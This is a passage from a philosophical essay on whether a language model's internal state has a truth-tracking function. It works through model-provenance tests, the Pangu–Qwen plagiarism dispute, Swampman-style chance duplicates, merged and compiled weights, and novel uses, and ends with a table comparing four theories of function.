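If none of 99 shuffles matches as closely, the p-value is 1 in 100. Using faster versions of the test, Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models, or 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 that were related. In one related pair, developers had trained the later model on 750 billion more tokens. Another version first matches units that behave alike, so nobody can hide a model's ancestry just by shuffling its units. It can also trace separate parts of a model, such as the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that became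 layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

However, a model's ancestry differs from its selection history. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models, using two sets of random starting numbers and two collections of text. Their test linked models that shared starting numbers, even when the training text differed, but found no significant link between models that shared only the text. The text determined which predictions training favored, whereas the starting numbers were not selected for anything. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if one learned by imitating the other's answers.

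The tests work so well partly because they rely on features that training exerts no pressure to change. Zhang and Goldstein point out that a model's internal coordinates can rotate without affecting its output, so training gets no signal about their orientation and mostly leaves it unchanged. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces models by a preference for certain tokens that comes from the random initial weights and remains detectable throughout training. On the selected-effects account, features like these have no function, although they are excellent evidence of descent. They also show that a feature can survive long training without having been useful during it.

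Other tests need only a model's outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models' probabilities of producing a single token. A model that one company marketed as its own was 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the same as the median distance between two deployments of the same model (0.140). But the method placed a known descendant of Llama 3.3 closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, probably because heavy later training had changed its outputs.

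Tests of training data provide evidence more relevant to function. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish several collections of web text. The classifier could then identify, surprisingly well, which collection a model had learned from by using the model's output. This is evidence about what pretraining favored, but not about what raters later approved. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* tests whether a suspect model's memory of a developer's training text reflects the order in which the developer used it. This test is more exact, but it requires the developer's records.

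A test of origin can therefore show which earlier training belongs to a model's history. To say what T is for, researchers would still need to know what that training rewarded and whether it shaped T.

### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's evidence came from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which compared the two models' attention weights. These weights control how information moves between tokens.

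Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers vary (the standard deviation) in each of the four main sets of attention weights in every layer, which gives four curves per model. They rescaled the curves and measured how similar their shapes were, with 1 meaning identical. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Qwen, which means expanding an ordinary model into one with many specialized blocks, called experts, and then training it further. Another model, which its developers openly described as upcycled, also had curves much like its parent's.

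Huawei's AI lab replied the next day that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in the released code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The notice is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, and reusing code doesn't require reusing weights. Later anonymous posts from inside the company alleged continued training on competitors' models, as Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports.

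The correlation is suggestive but not conclusive. Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, so similar training methods might account for some of the resemblance. Bin Adil and Aamir, whose tool uses the same measurement and three others, say that such tests can show only that one model's weights are statistically consistent with descent from another's. In a comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein listed the origin of Pangu Pro MoE as unclear.

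Suppose that Pangu contains a state like T. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, only Huawei's training could have given T a selected function. If Huawei started from Qwen, T might also have inherited a function from Alibaba's training. T's function could therefore depend on which history is true, even though the weights are the same. The history matters less if, as Godfrey-Smith argued, recent selection is what counts. Huawei's technical documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, which would have maintained or reshaped most of the states that matter for predicting text, whether or not Huawei started from Qwen. The dispute would then matter mainly for states that this training neither maintained nor reshaped. On the other three accounts, the dispute matters only as a clue to what the model is likely to do.

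### A chance duplicate

An ordinary copy of a weights file keeps the original's history, because it has those weights only as a result of the original's training. A chance duplicate would have the same weights by coincidence, and so would lack that history. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, 128 billion random bits would have to match. A test of origin would wrongly identify the duplicate as a copy, because such tests rule out coincidence on the grounds that it is so improbable.

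In the human version of this case, Davidson's Swampman (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact double of a living person. Davidson accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, because Swampman would talk and act just like the original.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses the example of a heart attack to explain the case for Davidson's verdict. A clot blocks a man's artery, and at that moment his exact double appears nearby. The man's heart is failing at its function, because selection among his ancestors gave it the function of pumping. The double's "heart" has no such history, so there is nothing it is supposed to do and it can't be failing. Selected-effects theorists apply the same reasoning to thought. A belief can be true or false only if some standard applies to it, and they hold that no standard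 applies to Swampman's states.

Lalor says that Millikan and Neander also deny that Swampman could gain thoughts by learning. In their view, learning depends on basic perceptual capacities whose functions come from evolution. Neander says that Swampman would at best acquire "replica-beliefs".

Papineau and Millikan answer the intuition by saying that their theories are about how representation actually works, not about what people mean by the word. Papineau compares teleosemantics to the claim that water is H2O. Philosophers can imagine another liquid that behaves exactly like water, but this doesn't cast doubt on the chemistry of real water. The reply is reasonable for Swampman, who will never exist. It helps less with neural networks, because engineers do make networks whose weights no training process selected as a whole, and a theory of actual cases has to cover them.

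According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but holds that they could acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback and his successful behavior stabilized. Lalor thinks much less contact with the world might be enough. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand already moving as if to shoo a fly. If there happens to be a fly and his eyes follow it, Lalor counts the states guiding his hand as being about the fly from then on.

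A duplicate network with fixed weights can't learn in this way. But T could still acquire a selected function within days or weeks if people kept the duplicate because T's answers were right. The duplicate would then have lasted partly because of what T did, and Shea accepts this as one of the processes that can give T a function. If people also copied the duplicate for that reason, T in the copies would meet Millikan's requirement of a history of copying.

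Some accounts don't require even this delay. Williams refers readers to Jonny Lee's "Rise of the swamp creatures" (2021), which discusses alternatives to past reward, including Maley and Piccinini's goal-based account. On such an account, it is enough that people regularly rely on T, even if this doesn't affect whether they keep the duplicate.

### Optimized by a process, or only in structure

Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if a process such as evolution or gradient descent made it good at its job. It is structurally optimized if assuming that it is good at a certain job helps predict what it is like and what it does. When Swampman first appears, his thoughts are not historically optimized, but they are structurally optimized for matching the world, because assuming that they match it would let us predict him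 well.

Demski leaves open whether meaning requires history or only structure, because each answer has a drawback. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas may briefly form the shape "1+1=2". If structure is enough, this accident means something, at least when considered on its own. Requiring history avoids that result, but then Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing either. The gas would disperse, but Demski suggests that Swampman's brain might quickly solve the problem by correcting his thoughts as he looked around.

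A commenter on the essay proposes a test that includes Swampman and excludes the gas. In a frog, the visual system produces a state, and the system that controls the tongue uses it. Swampman has the same producers and users, whatever its origin, while the gas has neither. A duplicate of a trained network also passes this test, since its earlier layers produce T and its later layers use it.

But structure alone may not make T truth-directed. In the invented example, the raters' opinions predict T better than the truth does. If a program had scored the original's answers in training, the history would suggest that T is directed at the truth, but the structure would suggest that it is directed at the raters' opinions. The commenter also admits that, without a history, several users of a state might be equally good candidates for determining what it is about.

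### Averaged weights

People who share models online often merge them. In the simplest kind of merge, each weight is an average of the corresponding weights in two parent models:

merged weight = a × (weight in A) + (1 − a) × (weight in B)

where a is A's share. This usually works only if both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because their weights then still correspond closely.

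Bin Adil and Aamir show that a merged model's weights often reveal which models were combined and in what proportions. Their method compares how each model's weights differ from those of the base model. In a small invented example, fine-tuning changed two weights by (0.2, 0) in parent A and by (0, 0.4) in parent B. If the merge differs from the base by (0.1, 0.2), it must contain half of each parent's change. They also tested the method on a real merge, Monarch-7B, whose creator had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents. The method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it needs a list of possible parents. When they left another model's true parent off the list, the method gave one of that model's grandparents a share of 0.44.

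No one trained the merged network, so its combination of weights was never rewarded in training. This is a problem for a simple version of the selected-effects account. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a teleosemantic view on which a weight configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the training loss, and the merged configuration had no such role.

The selected-effects theorist can appeal to inheritance instead. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts whose pumping benefited their owners, even though it has never benefited anyone itself. Similarly, if training favored T in both parent models because it marked truth, and averaging preserved the tendency to produce T, then T has the function of marking truth in the merged model too.

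This gets harder when the parents' functions conflict. Suppose that a program checked A's answers, while raters judged B's. On one of the 40 questions where the raters are wrong, A's T reads +3, toward the truth, and B's reads −1, toward the raters' answer. If the readings averaged exactly as the weights do, which is only roughly true at best, the merged T would read

3a − (1 − a) = 4a − 1

The merged model would then answer correctly whenever A's share was more than a quarter. But nothing in either parent's training favored any particular share, so we can't use the history to choose between the two functions. This problem is rare in biology, because a child's parents usually both descend from animals whose hearts were good for the same thing. The theorist could say that T has inherited both functions, or that it has no definite function on those questions.

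Selection after merging could settle the question. Someone might try 20 shares, test each merge on questions with known answers, and keep the best one. Choosing among whole networks is more literally selection than gradient descent is. If the chosen merge did best because T marked truth, T would gain a truth-directed function even though no one had trained the merged weights.

### Weights compiled from a program

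Engineers can also make a network without training. Tracr, a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. For example, if a programmer writes a program that checks whether the brackets in a text are balanced, Tracr produces a network that carries out the same steps. The programmer knows which state marks balanced brackets because the program specifies it.

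An engineer designed this state, so it has a clear function on most versions of the selected-effects account, even though no reward ever shaped it. Demski describes a chain of optimization for language models: gradient descent optimized the model, a human optimized gradient descent, and evolution optimized the human. A compiled network has a shorter chain that skips gradient descent, and a duplicate that arose by chance has none. A hammer also gets its purpose through such a chain, from people who wanted to drive in nails and whose ability to want things has its own history of selection.

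Design also makes malfunction easy to recognize. If the programmer makes a mistake and the network accepts an unbalanced bracket, the state has failed to do what the programmer intended.

A compiled T could even have a truth-directed function when a trained T with identical behavior did not. Suppose a programmer wants a state that marks the true answers to the 1,000 questions, asks the raters for those answers and compiles them into a network. If the raters are wrong about 40 questions, T fails on those 40, because the programmer wanted truth. The same errors could be successes in a T that developers had trained on the raters' approval.

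Even if the developers of the trained model also wanted truth, their intention gives a function to the whole model, not to a state like T that nobody planned. Whether T inherits a function from the model depends on how T contributes, and T contributed to the rewards by marking opinion.

### A state that no earlier input produced

An unusual prompt can put a trained network into a state it has never been in. For example, a prompt might define "blick" as an odd number greater than 50, then ask whether 73 is blick. If no one has used the word this way before, training can't have favored the particular state that marks "73 is blick" as true.

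Millikan's notion of a derived function covers this case. The new state can take its function from the mechanism that produced it, as the chameleon's skin does on an unfamiliar surface, so it doesn't need a history of its own. Suppose training favored a general mechanism that reads definitions and marks whether statements fit them. When the mechanism processes "73 is blick", its function is to mark whether 73 is an odd number greater than 50, and marking this incorrectly is a malfunction. The model doesn't need to gain a new function during the conversation, though Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models sometimes do.

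But a derived function can be truth-directed only if the general function it derives from is. If training favored the mechanism for marking what raters would accept, then its function on an unfamiliar question is also to mark what raters would accept. With "blick", that is the same as marking what is true, because any careful rater would apply the definition, but the two might differ on a new scientific question.

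Some prompts may also bypass the mechanism. A string of random symbols could push T to an extreme value even though it contains no claim. The resulting state would be more like a chameleon's skin splashed with paint. The skin still has the function of matching its surroundings, but the paint has no derived function, because the animal's color-matching mechanism didn't produce it.

The rival accounts also have trouble with a state that occurs only once. On Boorse's version of the goal-contribution account, such a state can perform a function without having it, just as a pocketbook can stop a bullet without having that function. The propensity and organizational accounts do better if they are applied to the standing tendency that produced the state, since the model may use that tendency in many conversations.

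### A new use

People also use networks for things that no one trained them to do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that helps a bank decide who gets a mortgage. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases and rewarded it for matching the credit scores that human assessors had given. The bank treats the network's output as a measure of an applicant's creditworthiness, although during training the programmers never compared that output with whether people repaid their loans.

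SmartCredit is in much the same position as a T shaped by raters. On a strict reading of the selected-effects account, its function is to match the assessors. If an assessor would have underrated a reliable borrower and SmartCredit does the same, it has worked correctly, even though the bank loses a good customer. On a looser reading, the assessors' scores were meant to track creditworthiness, so the network inherited that function.

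The selected-effects theorist can have a clearer answer once a system has been in use for some time. Suppose the bank compares SmartCredit with a rival system after five years and keeps SmartCredit because it predicted repayment better. On Godfrey-Smith's view, SmartCredit may now be for predicting repayment, because the bank kept it for doing that. If the bank had never reviewed the system, SmartCredit would have persisted without being selected for anything new.

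The same applies if fact-checkers adopt a model whose T learned to mark raters' opinions. On the goal-contribution account, T gains a truth-directed function as soon as the fact-checkers regularly rely on it to find out what is true. On the propensity account, it gains one when its accuracy starts to make them more likely to keep the model. On the selected-effects account, it gains one only once they have kept or copied the model because of T's accuracy. Until then, on this account, T's errors on the 40 questions are a problem for the fact-checkers but not malfunctions.

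### The four accounts compared

In the table below, "yes" means that T specifically has the function of tracking truth. Each answer depends on T's effects as well as its origin. For example, a T that keeps customers by marking their opinions would get a "no" on the propensity account in every row.

| Case | Selected-effects account | Propensity account | Goal-contribution account | Organizational account |
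|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed or disputed history | Yes, if training did favor T for marking truth, even if no one can show it | Yes, if marking truth makes the model more likely to stay in use | Yes, if marking truth regularly serves the goal in question | Yes, if T maintains a system by marking truth and the system maintains T |
| Chance duplicate | No at first; yes once people have kept or copied it because T marks truth | Yes, if it has a natural habitat where marking truth helps it last | Yes, once marking truth regularly serves a goal | Possibly from the start, if T and a self-maintaining system already depend on each other in this way |
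| Averaged weights | Yes, if both parents' training favored T for marking truth and the merge preserved it, or if someone chose the merge for that reason | Yes, if marking truth helps keep the merged model in use | Yes, if the merged T regularly serves a goal by marking truth | Yes, if the merged model belongs to a system that T helps maintain by marking truth and that maintains T |
| Compiled weights | Yes, if the programmer designed T to mark truth | Yes, if marking truth makes people more likely to keep the network | Yes, if marking truth regularly serves a goal; on the intention view, design is enough | Yes, if T and the system that uses it maintain each other through T's accuracy |
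| State that occurs for the first time | Yes, if it comes from a mechanism that training favored for tracking truth | Yes, if the tendency behind it helps the model last by tracking truth | It can perform the function once, but has it only if the contribution recurs | Yes, if the tendency behind it meets the conditions |
| New use | Only after people have kept or copied the model because T marks truth in that use | Yes, once marking truth improves the model's chances in its new habitat | Yes, once the new users regularly benefit from T's marking truth | Yes, if the new use makes T part of a system that it maintains by marking truth and that maintains it |
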